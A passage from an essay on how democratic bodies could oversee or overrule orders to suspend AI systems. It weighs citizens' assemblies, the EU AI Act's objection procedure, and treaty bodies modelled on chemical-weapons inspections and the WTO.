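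Himmelreich is right about individual orders, where a court and a legislative override work better than an assembly. The case for an assembly is stronger where legislators have avoided the question. None of the American bills states what probability of disaster is too high, and 150 citizens with six months and good witnesses might give Congress an answer it would be embarrassed to ignore. The injustice objection also has some force, since a welfare claimant wrongly flagged by software needs her money back and a quick appeal more than a seat in an assembly.

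### International bodies

The EU's AI Act already contains the nearest thing to an international override of a suspension order. When a national authority restricts a system, other countries' authorities can object, and the European Commission decides whether the restriction was justified. If the Commission finds it unjustified, the country must withdraw it. Elected politicians do not make this decision, but EU legislators wrote the procedure and can change it, and the Commission answers to the European Parliament.

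Outside the EU, no parliament has that role. On 23 November 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera. In 2023 three leaders of OpenAI had already suggested an authority modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. The authority would inspect the most powerful AI systems and could restrict their deployment. The UN's existing panel of 40 scientists on AI only assesses evidence.

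Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, one country can demand a surprise inspection of another, and the inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of a 41-member council vote within 12 hours to stop it. An AI treaty could let inspectors halt a training run under a similar rule, so that the halt would stand unless three quarters of a council voted against it. On a council of the same size, a government that thought the halt was a mistake would have to persuade 30 others, and its citizens could vote out only their own government if they disliked the result. No country has ever requested a surprise inspection under the convention, so nobody knows how well the voting rule would work.

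A World Trade Organization ruling takes effect unless every member, including the country that won, agrees to reject it, so in practice no one can overrule it. The United States objected for years to what it saw as overreach by the organisation's appeal judges. Without a workable lawful way to overrule them, it sabotaged the appeals system by blocking new appointments until, in December 2019, too few judges remained to hear a case. A body that halted AI models might meet the same response from the countries where the developers are based.

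The countermajoritarian objection is hardest to meet when the body is created by treaty. A national parliament can abolish a national commission by ordinary law, but changing a treaty requires many governments to agree, and leaving it frees other countries' developers from the same limits. Some of the votes on the body would belong to governments that their own people did not choose. A treaty without China would not cover some of the leading developers, but if China joined, its government could help suspend a system that Danish hospitals use and the Danish parliament wants to keep.

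Purely national control also has a democratic defect. People in Kenya may suffer from an epidemic that an American model helped to cause, but they cannot vote for Congress. Bogiatzis-Gibbons adopts the principle that people affected by an activity should have a say in it. By that principle, an international body might be more democratic than any national one. Bogiatzis-Gibbons nevertheless expects states to keep control of enforcement and refuse votes to foreigners, and thinks international forums can mainly press governments to compromise.

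A treaty could respect that limit by addressing its orders to governments, which would carry them out under their own laws. Each parliament could then refuse publicly and explain its decision to voters and other countries. Congress can already do something similar by passing a statute that overrides an earlier treaty in American courts, although the United States remains in breach of the treaty under international law. But if every parliament can refuse, a halt depends on the few countries that host the most capable models, and their legislators would hear most from the companies and workers who stood to lose from it.
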